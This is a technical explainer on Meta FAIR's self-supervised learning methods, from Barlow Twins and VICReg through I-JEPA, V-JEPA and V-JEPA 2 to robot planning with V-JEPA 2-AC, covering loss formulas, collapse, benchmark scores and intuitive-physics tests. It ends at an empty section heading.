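# Barlow Twins, VICReg and the JEPA world models from Meta's FAIR lab

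## Barlow Twins and VICReg: learning from images without labels

Barlow Twins, VICReg, I-JEPA, V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 are methods for training neural networks on unlabelled images and video. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and colleagues at FAIR, the AI research lab of Facebook (now Meta), published them between 2021 and 2025. Barlow Twins and VICReg came first, and learn by comparing two altered copies of an image. The other three are joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, which learn by predicting hidden parts of an image or video. LeCun presents the series as groundwork for machines that plan with a learned model of the world, and argues that engineers could make such machines safe by design.

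The listed affiliations connect VICReg partly to Paris, but they show no such connection for Barlow Twins. *Barlow Twins* (Zbontar, Jing and colleagues, 2021) lists only Facebook AI Research (FAIR) and, for LeCun, New York University. When *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) was written, Adrien Bardes was a doctoral student at both FAIR and a joint group of Inria, the French computer science institute, and the École normale supérieure in Paris. He was on a French fellowship that ties a PhD to a company. Jean Ponce belonged to the same Paris group and to New York University, and LeCun to FAIR and New York University. Neither paper names the FAIR office where anyone worked.

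### Training without labels, and how it fails

In supervised learning, people label each training image and the network learns to reproduce the labels. Self-supervised learning gets its training signal from the data itself. It produces an encoder, a network that turns an image into a representation, which is a list of numbers that other programs can use for later tasks. The Barlow Twins and VICReg papers, both from 2021, mainly use a ResNet-50, a standard image network whose representation has 2,048 numbers.

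Researchers usually test a representation with frozen evaluation. They stop training the encoder, put a single linear layer on top, and train only that layer to name the object in each picture. If such a simple classifier can sort the images, the encoder must already have separated the categories. This last step uses labels, so the score measures how well a linear layer can predict them from what the encoder learned without them. The usual dataset is ImageNet, whose main version has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images. *Growing to See* (2026) still uses this split.

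Joint-embedding methods learn without labels by training an encoder to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph, since both copies still show the same thing. However, the network can match every pair perfectly by ignoring its input and giving the same output for everything, a failure called collapse. In partial collapse, the outputs differ between images, but all their components repeat the same information.

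Earlier methods used two main remedies. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR push the outputs for different images apart, which works best with large batches. BYOL trains one network to predict the output of a slowly updated copy of itself, with a "stop-gradient" that keeps training corrections from flowing through the copy.

BYOL works well, although a network that collapsed, giving the same output for every image, would perfectly satisfy its stated objective. In practice, training doesn't reach that solution. Zbontar and colleagues preferred a loss (the number that training tries to make small) that would be high for a collapsed network.

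### Barlow Twins

Training starts with a batch of images, 2,048 by default. The program makes two distorted views of each image. For each view, it crops the image at random and resizes the crop, then, with some probability, flips it, changes its colours, turns it grey, blurs it or inverts its bright tones. The same encoder turns each view into a vector of 2,048 numbers, which a small extra network, the projector, expands to 8,192. This longer vector is the embedding, and the loss acts on it. After training, the researchers throw the projector away and keep the encoder.

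Call the embeddings of the two sets of views $Z^A$ and $Z^B$, and shift each component so that its average over the batch is zero. Component $i$ of one set and component $j$ of the other then have the correlation

$$C_{ij} = \frac{\sum_b z^A_{b,i}\, z^B_{b,j}}{\sqrt{\sum_b (z^A_{b,i})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_b (z^B_{b,j})^2}}$$

where $b$ runs over the images in the batch. Each entry lies between −1 and 1. Together the entries form the cross-correlation matrix, and the loss measures how far that matrix is from the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

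$$L = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2$$

The diagonal part is the invariance term. It is small when, for example, component 5 rises and falls across the batch in the same way for both views. The off-diagonal part is the redundancy term, which is small when component 5 is uncorrelated with component 6. Zbontar and colleagues found that the best weight for the redundancy term was $\lambda = 0.005$. With 8,192 components, this small weight applies to about 67 million off-diagonal entries, compared with 8,192 diagonal ones.

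Barlow Twins is named after the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who proposed in 1961 that the senses turn highly redundant input into a code with statistically independent components. The loss implements a weaker version of this idea, because zero correlation rules out only linear dependence. Two components can be uncorrelated even when one determines the other.

After 1,000 passes through ImageNet without labels, Barlow Twins reached 73.2% accuracy under frozen evaluation, compared with 76.5% for the same network trained with all the labels. This was a good score for 2021, though BYOL reached 74.3% and a clustering method called SwAV reached 75.3%. Self-supervised learning is useful in practice when images are plentiful but labels are few, and here the results were more striking. When Zbontar and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder (let it keep changing) on just 1% of the labels, about 13 images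 per class, it reached 55.0%, against 25.4% for a network trained on those labels alone.

Barlow Twins also reports shorter runs with parts of the loss removed, to test which ones mattered. Accuracy was 71.4% with the full loss, 57.3% with only the invariance term, and 0.1% with only the redundancy term, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. The invariance term penalizes full collapse, because a constant output cannot have a correlation of 1 with anything, but it doesn't stop all 8,192 components from repeating one another. The redundancy term doesn't reward agreement between the two views, so outputs with no useful relation to the image can satisfy it.

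In the same experiments, accuracy kept rising as the embedding grew, up to the largest size tested, even though the underlying representation stayed at 2,048 numbers. SimCLR and BYOL level off early. Accuracy dropped markedly when the researchers removed some of the distortions. Choosing the distortions reintroduces human judgement, because a designer who alters the colours is deciding that the representation should depend little on colour. The JEPAs are designed to avoid most of these choices.

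### VICReg

Barlow Twins divides every component by its own spread over the batch before comparing anything. VICReg, which Bardes and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2022, leaves the embeddings as they are and controls their spread directly. The name stands for variance, invariance and covariance, one term of the loss for each. For a batch of $n$ images with $d$-dimensional embeddings $Z$ and $Z'$, the invariance term is the average squared distance between the two views:

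$$s(Z,Z') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert z_i - z'_i \rVert^2$$

The variance term is positive whenever the standard deviation of a component falls below 1, and zero above that:

$$v(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z^j) + 0.0001}\right)$$

The covariance term adds up the squares of the off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix $C(Z)$, which records how pairs of components vary together:

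$$c(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i \neq j} [C(Z)]_{ij}^2$$

With the weights that Bardes and colleagues chose, the whole loss is

$$\ell = 25\, s(Z,Z') + 25\,[v(Z) + v(Z')] + 1\,[c(Z) + c(Z')]$$

A toy example with four images and two-dimensional embeddings shows what each term does. The two views of each image have identical embeddings, so the invariance term is zero throughout.

| Embeddings of the four images | Variance term, per view | Covariance term, per view | VICReg loss | Barlow Twins loss |
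|---|---|---|---|---|
| all at (0, 0) | 0.99 | 0 | 49.5 | undefined (0 divided by 0) |
| (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 1.78 | 3.6 | 0.01 |
| the four corners (±1, ±1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row shows full collapse. Each standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.0001} = 0.01$, which is 0.99 below the target, so the two views, each weighted by 25, add 49.5 to the loss. In the middle row the points spread out, but the second number always equals the first and so adds no information. The variance of each component and the covariance are both 4/3 (the formula divides by $n-1$), and the loss is about 3.6. At the four corners every image has its own position, the two numbers are uncorrelated, and the loss is zero.

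The choice of weights can determine whether the network collapses. With all three set to 1 in the toy case, full collapse has a loss of 1.98, lower than the 3.6 of the middle row, because shrinking everything to a point also removes covariance. Something similar seems to happen in real training, where Bardes and colleagues found that weights of 1, 1 and 1 led to collapse on ImageNet. In short runs of 100 passes, weights of 5, 5 and 1 gave 68.1%, and the chosen 25, 25 and 1 gave 68.6%. Without the variance term, the network collapsed with or without the covariance term. Invariance and variance together, with no covariance term, reached 57.5%, very close to the Barlow Twins result with its invariance term alone.

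Bardes and colleagues also wrote that it was "crucial" to put the threshold on the standard deviation. They argued that with a threshold on the variance, the force pushing embeddings apart fades as the embeddings shrink, and training collapses. Dizayee (2026) seems to have been the first to test this, in *The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin*, by training small networks with both versions on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images. At the default weight, both scored about 89.5%. As the weight on the variance term was lowered, the variance version collapsed between 0.4 and 0.35, while the standard-deviation version did not collapse until between 0.01 and 0.003. The argument about the fading force was therefore right, but "crucial" was too strong. At least in this one small setup, using the standard deviation lets the weight go 35 to 130 times lower before training collapses. EB-JEPA,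 a code library that FAIR released for later work in this line, still uses the standard-deviation version.

On ImageNet, VICReg reached 73.2% under frozen evaluation after full-length training, the same as Barlow Twins, and 54.8% with 1% of the labels. Its advantage over Barlow Twins is greater freedom in how to build the two branches, the networks that process the two views. Barlow Twins compares components across branches, which works best when both branches produce similar statistics. VICReg applies its variance and covariance terms to each branch separately, so the branches can have different weights or designs, or take different kinds of input.

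The evidence for this advantage is consistent, though the experiments are modest. When Bardes and colleagues stopped the branches from sharing weights, VICReg lost 2.1 points and Barlow Twins lost 4.5. When they paired photographs with captions, VICReg ranked the right caption first 33.6% of the time, compared with 31.4% for Barlow Twins. On a set of 2,000 environmental sounds, with the raw waveform in one branch and its spectrogram in the other, VICReg reached 78.4% accuracy, Barlow Twins 75.4% and a simple supervised network 72.7%. Bardes and colleagues acknowledge that the best systems of the time scored around 95% on those sounds with heavier methods.

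VICReg does not need to normalise its embeddings, and doing so lowered its score by 0.2 points. Its extra network, called the expander, still normalises its hidden layers in the standard setup, and removing that normalisation lowered the score by 1.2 points.

### What information theory adds

Both losses are recipes that work. Shwartz-Ziv, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Variance-Invariance-Covariance Regularization*, tried to put a principle under VICReg. Their team included LeCun and came from New York University, FAIR and the National University of Singapore. They start from mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A good embedding $Z$ of one view should reveal a lot about the other view $X'$, and a known inequality gives

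$$I(Z;X') \;\geq\; H(Z) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(z \mid x')\right]$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the entropy of the embeddings, roughly how widely and evenly they are spread. The last term measures how well a model $q$ predicts the embedding from the other view. Collapse makes the prediction trivial but minimizes the entropy, so the objective needs both terms.

If $q$ is Gaussian (a bell curve), the prediction term contains the squared distance between the two embeddings, which is VICReg's invariance term. The entropy term is harder to compute because there is no explicit formula for the entropy of the embeddings' distribution. The paper instead uses the entropy of a single Gaussian with the same covariance matrix. It proves, under some boundedness assumptions, that a diagonal covariance matrix maximises this approximation, which accounts for the covariance term. Larger diagonal entries increase it further,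 which accounts for the variance term.

An ordinary network involves no randomness, so the mutual information between its input and its output is infinite. The derivation avoids this problem by putting the randomness into the data, treating every image as the centre of a small Gaussian cloud that overlaps no other. With little noise, the outputs of real networks passed a test for being Gaussian, which is weak support for this approach, but with more noise they became less Gaussian.

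The substitution has a deeper problem. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given covariance, so VICReg raises an upper bound on the entropy, but not necessarily the entropy itself. If the toy example had 4,000 images, with a thousand on each corner of the square, the loss would still be zero even though a thousand different images shared each point. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) gives a milder example, in which points spread evenly through a cube get the same VICReg entropy estimate as a Gaussian of equal variance, though their true entropy is lower by about 0.18 natural units per dimension. This gap is one reason for SIGReg, the penalty in *LeJEPA* (2025) by Randall Balestriero and LeCun, which pushes the whole distribution towards a Gaussian shape.

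The gap matters somewhat in practice. When Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues replaced VICReg's spread terms with better entropy estimates, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 89.3% to 90.4% with a lower bound on the entropy, and to 90.3% with a tighter upper bound. They credit the lower bound with superior results, as theory would predict. Their numbers are less clear, because with VICReg the tighter upper bound did better in four of the five comparisons. They also derive a bound on the error of a later classifier, and this bound falls as the two views agree more closely and as the embeddings fill more dimensions. They lacked the computing budget to test larger datasets, and they warn that their assumptions may not hold everywhere.

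Barlow Twins also draws on information theory, relating its loss to the "information bottleneck", the idea that a representation should keep information about the image and drop information about the distortion. Again the argument assumes Gaussian embeddings. When Zbontar and colleagues optimised the resulting formula directly, it fell short of the best results, so they replaced it with the simpler sum of squared correlations. Information theory helps explain why these losses have the parts they do, but their exact form came from trial and error.

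### Where image encoders stand in 2026

DINOv3, a much larger self-supervised encoder from Meta, has since surpassed the 73.2% scores. It reached 88.4% on ImageNet under frozen evaluation in 2025, within a point of the best encoders trained on captioned images (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, *DINOv3*, 2025). In October 2026, *CODI* (2026) still excluded DINOv3 when it claimed the lead in tracking objects through video.

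Scale explains much of the gap. DINOv3 has 7 billion parameters and learned from 1.689 billion images, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026). It scales up a method in which, as *PoseBench* (2026) describes it, a student network learns to match the output of a teacher network. To avoid collapse, the method uses a slowly updated copy of the student as the teacher. Barlow Twins and VICReg had shown how to avoid collapse without this kind of device, but the JEPAs also went back to it.

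## I-JEPA, V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2: predicting hidden parts of images and video

Barlow Twins and VICReg train an encoder to ignore the differences between two altered copies of an image. A JEPA instead learns by predicting a hidden part of an image or video from the rest. Earlier methods also trained networks to fill in hidden parts, but the best-known ones for images, such as the masked autoencoder (MAE), reconstruct the missing pixels, while a JEPA predicts a representation of the missing part. LeCun set out this design in 2022, and FAIR built it first for images and then for video.

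### Why predict representations

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, 2025) uses an outdoor scene to explain why the model predicts representations instead of pixels. A network can learn to predict the path of a moving object, but not the exact position of each leaf on a tree. A pixel loss still penalizes every misplaced leaf. If the loss is a squared error, the best prediction is the average over all the possible leaf positions, a green blur, and some error remains however much the network has learned about trees. When the target is a learned representation, the encoder can leave out the leaf positions, so the predictor doesn't have to predict them.

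The same freedom makes collapse possible, because the output of an encoder that leaves out everything is perfectly predictable. *Anticipating Visual Representations from Unlabeled Video* (2015) had already proposed predicting the representation of a future frame, but took its targets from AlexNet, an existing image classifier. Fixed targets cannot collapse, but they contain only what the older network had learned. JEPAs learn their target representations during training, so they need protection against collapse.

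### I-JEPA

*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) introduced I-JEPA, the version for still images. Its networks are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and output one list of numbers per patch. With patches 14 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 256 of them. A training step goes as follows:

1. The target encoder processes the whole image and outputs a representation of every patch.
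2. The program picks four target blocks at random, each covering 15% to 20% of the image. The representations of the patches inside them are the targets.
3. The program picks a large context block, covering at least 85% of the image, and cuts out whatever overlaps the targets. About a quarter of the image's patches remain on average, and the encoder processes only these.
4. The predictor takes the encoder's output, together with the positions of the patches in one target block, and predicts their representations. It does this once for each block.

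The loss is the squared distance between predicted and actual representations, summed over the patches $j$ in each target block $B_i$ and averaged over the $M = 4$ blocks:

$$L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j \in B_i} \lVert \hat{s}_j - s_j \rVert^2$$

The target encoder processes the whole image before the program selects the blocks, so the representation of a patch on a bird's wing can reflect the rest of the bird.

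I-JEPA has no counterpart to VICReg's variance and covariance terms. Like BYOL, it prevents collapse with a stop-gradient and a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which serves as the target encoder. After each step, the copy's weights $\bar\theta$ move slightly towards the encoder's weights $\theta$:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \alpha\,\bar\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

where $\alpha$ is just below 1.

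Under frozen evaluation on ImageNet, I-JEPA reached 79.3%, and 81.1% with larger input images. An MAE of the same size as the 79.3% model reached 77.2%, and iBOT, a strong method that, unlike I-JEPA, uses altered copies, reached 81.0%. Barlow Twins and VICReg reached 73.2% with a much smaller network, so their scores are weak evidence of which training method is better. Training the 79.3% model took less than 72 hours on 16 A100 GPUs, under a tenth of the computation for the MAE. Each step was about 7% slower because the target encoder also has to run, but I-JEPA needed roughly a fifth as many steps.

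The best evidence for the leaf argument comes from an experiment in which the researchers changed only the kind of target, except that they trained the pixel version for longer. With 1% of the ImageNet labels, a linear layer on top of the encoder still reached only 40.7% accuracy when the encoder had been trained to predict pixels, compared with 66.9% when it had been trained to predict representations.

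Dropping the colour changes and other distortions helped on some tasks and hurt on others. I-JEPA did better than iBOT at judging distances in simple rendered scenes (72.4% against 62.8%), but worse at telling species apart in wildlife photographs (47.6% against 57.3%). The method still relies on human judgement to choose the masks. In a test with a smaller network and 1% of the labels, the four-block scheme scored 54.2%, while three other ways of hiding patches scored between 15.5% and 20.2%.

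### V-JEPA: from images to video

In video, consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a network could fill in a patch hidden in one frame by copying it from the next. V-JEPA therefore hides the same region in every frame of a clip. As Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, describe it, a clip has 16 frames and lasts about three seconds. The program cuts it into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and two frames, 1,568 in all at the standard resolution. The masks hide about 90% of them. The loss uses absolute differences instead of squared ones, which made training more stable:

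$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; \lVert P_\phi(E_\theta(x), \Delta_y) - \mathrm{sg}(\bar{E}_\theta(y)) \rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is the visible part, $y$ is the hidden part, $E_\theta$ is the encoder, $\bar{E}_\theta$ is the target encoder, and $P_\phi$ is the predictor. The term $\Delta_y$ gives the positions of the hidden blocks, and "sg" is the stop-gradient.

A constant output would still bring this loss to zero. Bardes and colleagues adapt an argument from BYOL to explain why training doesn't produce one. For a given encoder output, the best prediction under this loss is the median of the possible targets, and the remaining error is their spread around that median. The stop-gradient prevents the encoder from reducing this spread by making the targets less varied, so it can do so only by passing on more information about the visible part. The argument requires the predictor to stay close to optimal,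 and Bardes and colleagues hypothesize that the slowly updated target encoder ensures this. Their derivation also treats the representation as a single number.

Collapse remains a practical concern. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, stopped their V-JEPA runs before the learning rate became very small, because the encoders would then partly collapse. Collapse is also hard to detect from V-JEPA's loss, because it lowers that loss, whereas it raises VICReg's. *OmniRAS* (2026), which continues the training of a later V-JEPA on surgical video, notes that the loss can also fall without the representations improving. Researchers therefore have to test the encoder on other tasks to see whether it has improved.

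V-JEPA's loss gives no reason to expect that a linear layer can separate the categories, so Bardes and colleagues instead tested the frozen encoder with an attentive probe, a small attention network placed on top of it. On Kinetics-400, a set of videos of everyday activities, the probe scored 73.7%, compared with 56.7% for averaging the patches. Attentive-probe scores are not comparable with the linear scores for I-JEPA or Barlow Twins.

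V-JEPA was trained on 2 million videos and did best at recognizing motion. The short clips in Something-Something v2 have labels that describe the movement rather than the object, such as "throwing something" or "uncovering something". V-JEPA scored 72.2% on this dataset, against 50.6% for DINOv2 (the predecessor of DINOv3) and 50.0% for I-JEPA. But on ImageNet it scored only 77.4%, against 86.2% for DINOv2.

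Bardes and colleagues also repeated the comparison of targets for V-JEPA and found a smaller benefit from predicting representations. Predicting representations instead of pixels raised accuracy by 5.1 points on Kinetics-400 and 1.5 on ImageNet, but by only 0.2 on Something-Something v2 (66.2% against 66.0%). When they trained the encoder further on Kinetics-400 instead of freezing it, the difference there also shrank to 0.2. I-JEPA's much larger gap is probably due in part to its test, which trained a linear layer on very few labels and so favoured representations that need little further processing. V-JEPA has a clearer advantage in efficiency. It beat VideoMAE, a comparable model that predicts pixels, on every test with a frozen encoder after seeing a third fewer training clips.

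Another V-JEPA experiment bears on LeCun's larger plan, which needs models that predict the future. When the encoder saw only the early frames of each clip and the model had to predict the later ones, accuracy on Something-Something v2 fell from 67.4% to 63.6%, or to 49.8% when the encoder saw even fewer frames. V-JEPA learned better by filling gaps throughout a clip, often with later frames in view.

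### V-JEPA 2: the same method at a larger scale

V-JEPA 2 keeps this training objective and enlarges nearly everything else. Assran and colleagues assembled 22 million samples, made up of more than a million hours of video and about a million ImageNet pictures, which the program treats as videos where nothing moves. They then measured what each change added to the average accuracy on six classification tasks:

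| Change | Gain in points | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: 300 million parameters, 2 million videos | – | 84.2% |
| 22 million samples | 1.0 | 85.2% |
| 1 billion parameters | 1.5 | 86.7% |
| 252,000 training steps instead of 90,000 | 0.8 | 87.5% |
| Sharper images and clips of 64 frames instead of 16 | 0.7 | 88.2% |

Every step helped, but using eleven times as much data raised the average score by only one point. The choice of data mattered about as much as the amount. Most of the samples come from a large YouTube collection, and filtering that collection raised the average by 1.4 points in a separate test. The filter kept scenes that resembled the training sets of Kinetics, Something-Something v2 and two other benchmarks. Assran and colleagues excluded the benchmarks' validation videos, but the scores still partly reflect training on footage similar to the tests'.

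The following table gives results from their paper for several frozen encoders, all with a four-layer attentive probe.

| Encoder | Main training material | Something-Something v2 | Kinetics-400 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, higher resolution | video | 77.3% | 87.3% | 85.1% |
| V-JEPA 2, standard resolution | video | 75.3% | 86.6% | 84.6% |
| V-JEPA | video | 74.3% | 84.5% | 80.0% |
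| InternVideo2 | video with text | 69.7% | 89.4% | 85.8% |
| DINOv2 | images | 50.7% | 83.6% | 86.1% |
| SigLIP2 | images with text | 49.9% | 87.3% | 88.0% |

V-JEPA 2 is clearly ahead on motion and a few points behind the best image encoders on ImageNet. The image encoders process each frame separately, which puts them at a disadvantage on motion, so InternVideo2 is the fairer comparison there. V-JEPA 2 beats it by 5.6 points at standard resolution. At that resolution, V-JEPA 2's larger scale added 4.6 points over the first V-JEPA on ImageNet but only 1.0 on Something-Something v2, so the first V-JEPA already encoded most of what V-JEPA 2 encodes about motion.

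V-JEPA 2's most impressive result is in predicting people's next actions. Epic-Kitchens-100 consists of 100 hours of cooking, filmed from the cook's point of view. The model gets a clip that ends one second before an action starts and has to name the action, a verb and a noun, from 3,568 possibilities. Recall-at-5 is the share of cases in which the right answer is among the top five guesses, averaged over the kinds of action. V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7, against 27.6 for the previous best system, PlausiVL, which has eight times as many parameters and was built for this task. The predictor helps by supplying a predicted representation of the frame one second ahead, which a probe trained on labelled actions uses alongside the encoder's output. The advantage was larger for verbs (63.6 against 55.6) than for nouns (57.1 against 54.2), which fits an encoder that is better at motion than at appearance.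 Accuracy drops when the model has to predict more than a second ahead.

V-JEPA 2's encoder was trained without labels or text and outputs lists of numbers, so it can't answer questions about a video by itself. To add this ability, Assran and colleagues connected it to Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and trained the combination on 88.5 million images and videos paired with text. The combined system scored 84.0% on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about video, against 82.7% for the best earlier system of similar size. It beat that system on five of seven such tests and did worse on the other two.

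Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026), in *V-JEPA 2.1*, changed the training method itself. In V-JEPA 2 the loss covers only hidden patches, so nothing directly requires the outputs for visible patches to describe what is at those positions. V-JEPA 2.1 adds a loss on the visible patches, which *Human-JEPA* (2026) writes as

$$L = \lVert \hat{z}_{\text{hidden}} - \mathrm{sg}(z_{\text{hidden}}) \rVert_1 + \lambda\, \lVert \hat{z}_{\text{visible}} - \mathrm{sg}(z_{\text{visible}}) \rVert_1$$

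where $\hat{z}$ is a prediction, $z$ comes from the target encoder and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. The new version also applies the loss at several layers of the encoder, handles images and videos with separate input stages, and uses more data and larger models. The aim was better detail at each position, for tasks such as estimating depth. On the older tests the gains are small: 77.7% on Something-Something v2, up from 77.3%, and 40.8 on kitchen anticipation, up from 39.7.

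### Two tests of intuitive physics

Naming actions doesn't require a model of how objects behave. Two FAIR studies from 2025 tested for such a model more directly, with a method from research on infants, who look longer at events that seem impossible. Garrido and colleagues gave V-JEPA the first frames of a video and had it predict the representation of the next ones. They then measured the distance between the predicted representation and that of the actual frames, which they call "surprise". The test videos come in pairs that differ in one event. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen in both videos but comes out the other side in only one. V-JEPA passes if its surprise is higher for the impossible video, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

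On IntPhys, a benchmark of simple computer-generated scenes, V-JEPA was right 98% of the time without training for the task. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two language models that accept video stayed close to chance. On IntPhys's larger private test set, V-JEPA misjudged fewer than 1% of pairs, while people recruited online had misjudged 12.5% to 30%, depending on the property tested. But judging pairs favors a machine, which can compare exact numbers for two nearly identical videos. When V-JEPA and people judged each video alone, the gap was smaller. For vanishing objects, the error rate was 19% for V-JEPA and 24% for people.

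In the same study, V-JEPA scored only 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab, two other benchmarks. A smaller V-JEPA did not do significantly better than untrained networks when objects passed through each other or failed to move after a collision. For each property tested in GRASP and InfLevel-lab, the researchers gave V-JEPA the number of frames that produced its best score, so these results are closer to its best possible performance than to its typical performance.

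Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, then built a harder test, with 1,416 videos of realistic scenes. Objects go out of view for longer, sometimes because the camera turns away. Each scene has four videos, arranged so that an ending that is possible in one pair is impossible in the other. A ball that rolls straight on is normal on a clear path and impossible if there is a brick in the way, so a model can't succeed by learning that certain movements look odd. The researchers ran the older benchmark alongside:

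| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos (video generator) | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 (predicts pixels) | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (language model) | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | 70% to 87.5% | 96.4% |

The human figures come from different procedures. The IntPhys 2 score is a majority vote of three people, which removes many individual mistakes. But people judged each video alone, while V-JEPA 2 had the easier task of comparing pairs. Its 57.5% is also its best result across about a dozen settings. On a held-out set, where the researchers ran it only once, V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4%, or 97 of 172 pairs. Random guessing would score at least that high about one time in twenty.

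Bordes and colleagues see memory as a notable reason for the drop. V-JEPA works on clips of three or four seconds, so it has no information about an object that disappeared before the clip began. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because V-JEPA was already weak on objects passing through each other, one of the four principles in IntPhys 2, and scores stayed near chance even with a fixed camera. The two studies are more consistent than they appear from their headline numbers, because V-JEPA detects when a single object vanishes, jumps or changes shape in a short, simple scene but mostly fails to do so in longer, more realistic ones.

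The comparison also weakens one conclusion of the first study, that predicting in a learned abstract space is "the key aspect". Cosmos works with compressed video, but its compression is designed to reproduce the picture, so Bordes and colleagues class it with the pixel predictors. It scored 85.4% on the old benchmark, almost as much as V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA 2 scored 11 points lower on that benchmark than a V-JEPA encoder of the same size, despite having learned from about eleven times as many samples. Predicting representations is evidently one way to learn these regularities, but a generator that keeps fine visual detail can learn many of them too.

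Garrido and colleagues suggest that a system may have to handle objects itself to learn how they interact. V-JEPA learns only from video, and its predictor has no input for actions, so it cannot compare what would happen if a robot pushed a cup or left it alone. V-JEPA 2-AC, a version for robots, adds that input.

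## Robot planning with V-JEPA 2-AC and later world models

A robot that plans needs a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. Assran and colleagues built one on top of the already trained V-JEPA 2 encoder and named it V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

### From video encoder to planner

Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters. They used just under 62 hours of data from Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people steer a Franka arm, a common research robot, by remote control. The clips were four seconds long, at four frames per second, and had no labels for the task or for whether the attempt succeeded.

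Each frame comes with seven numbers for the state of the gripper: three for its position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. The action between two frames is the change in these numbers. The predictor uses the frames, states and actions so far to predict the representation of the next frame. The loss is the absolute difference between this prediction and the encoder's output for that frame. A second loss term runs the predictor on its own output for two steps, because errors accumulate when a planner chains predictions. The frozen encoder supplies fixed targets, so collapse is not a danger.

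To set a task, a person provides a picture of the goal, which the encoder turns into a representation $z_g$. The planner then looks for the actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$ with the lowest cost:

$$E(a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1$$

Here $z_k$ represents the current camera picture, $s_k$ is the state of the gripper, and $P$ is the predicted representation after $T$ steps. In the reported comparison $T$ was 1, and one decision went as follows:

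1. The camera takes a picture, and the encoder computes $z_k$.
2. The program draws 800 candidate actions from a bell curve centred on no movement, each limited to about 13 cm.
3. The predictor predicts the result of each candidate, and the program computes its distance from the goal.
4. The program keeps the best candidates, shifts and narrows the bell curve to fit them, and draws again, for ten rounds in all.
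5. The arm carries out the action at the centre of the final curve. Then the camera takes a new picture and the process starts over.

Taking a new picture at each step matters because single decisions are imprecise. In one test, the movement with the best score was in the right direction but only about half as long as the correct one. The arm still got within 4 cm of its target by correcting itself at each step.

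### The trials on two Franka arms

Assran and colleagues tested the planner on robot arms in two labs that do not appear in Droid, without collecting training data in either. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot behaviour. Octo was trained on over a million recorded trajectories and then on all of Droid, while V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor was trained on 23,000. Each figure below averages ten trials in each lab.

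| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so a score of 65% is compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 82%. Most of the gaps between the two models are still too large to be luck. The exceptions are moving the box, where the models did about equally well, and grasping it, where 5 successes against 0 is borderline. V-JEPA 2-AC also did better at picking and placing the box than at grasping it, even though the first task includes the second, so the two sets of trials probably weren't equally hard.

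In one of the labs, Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, a video generator with 7 billion parameters that they had trained further on Droid. Cosmos took 4 minutes per action with 80 candidates per round, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with ten times as many, making it about 150 times faster per candidate. Cosmos reached positions in 80% of trials and matched V-JEPA 2-AC at grasping the box (20%), but it never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place. The comparison is strong evidence that V-JEPA 2-AC plans faster, but weaker evidence about the quality of the predictions, because Cosmos had fewer candidates and, as far as Assran and colleagues knew, nobody had used it to control a robot before. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) points out a drawback of the faster approach, which is that a JEPA outputs no readable picture, so a person cannot look at the outcome it predicts.

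The more serious limitation is that the planner looks only one step ahead. It picks the movement that immediately makes the scene most like the goal picture, which fails when a task first requires a detour. For pick-and-place, people therefore did the long-range planning themselves by supplying three goal pictures: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The program switched between them on a fixed schedule of 4, 10 and 4 steps.

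Assran and colleagues also chose the camera position by hand, trying several until one worked well in all their experiments. The predictor has to infer from the image which way the arm will move, and the robot's base is often out of view.

### Planning from a single goal picture

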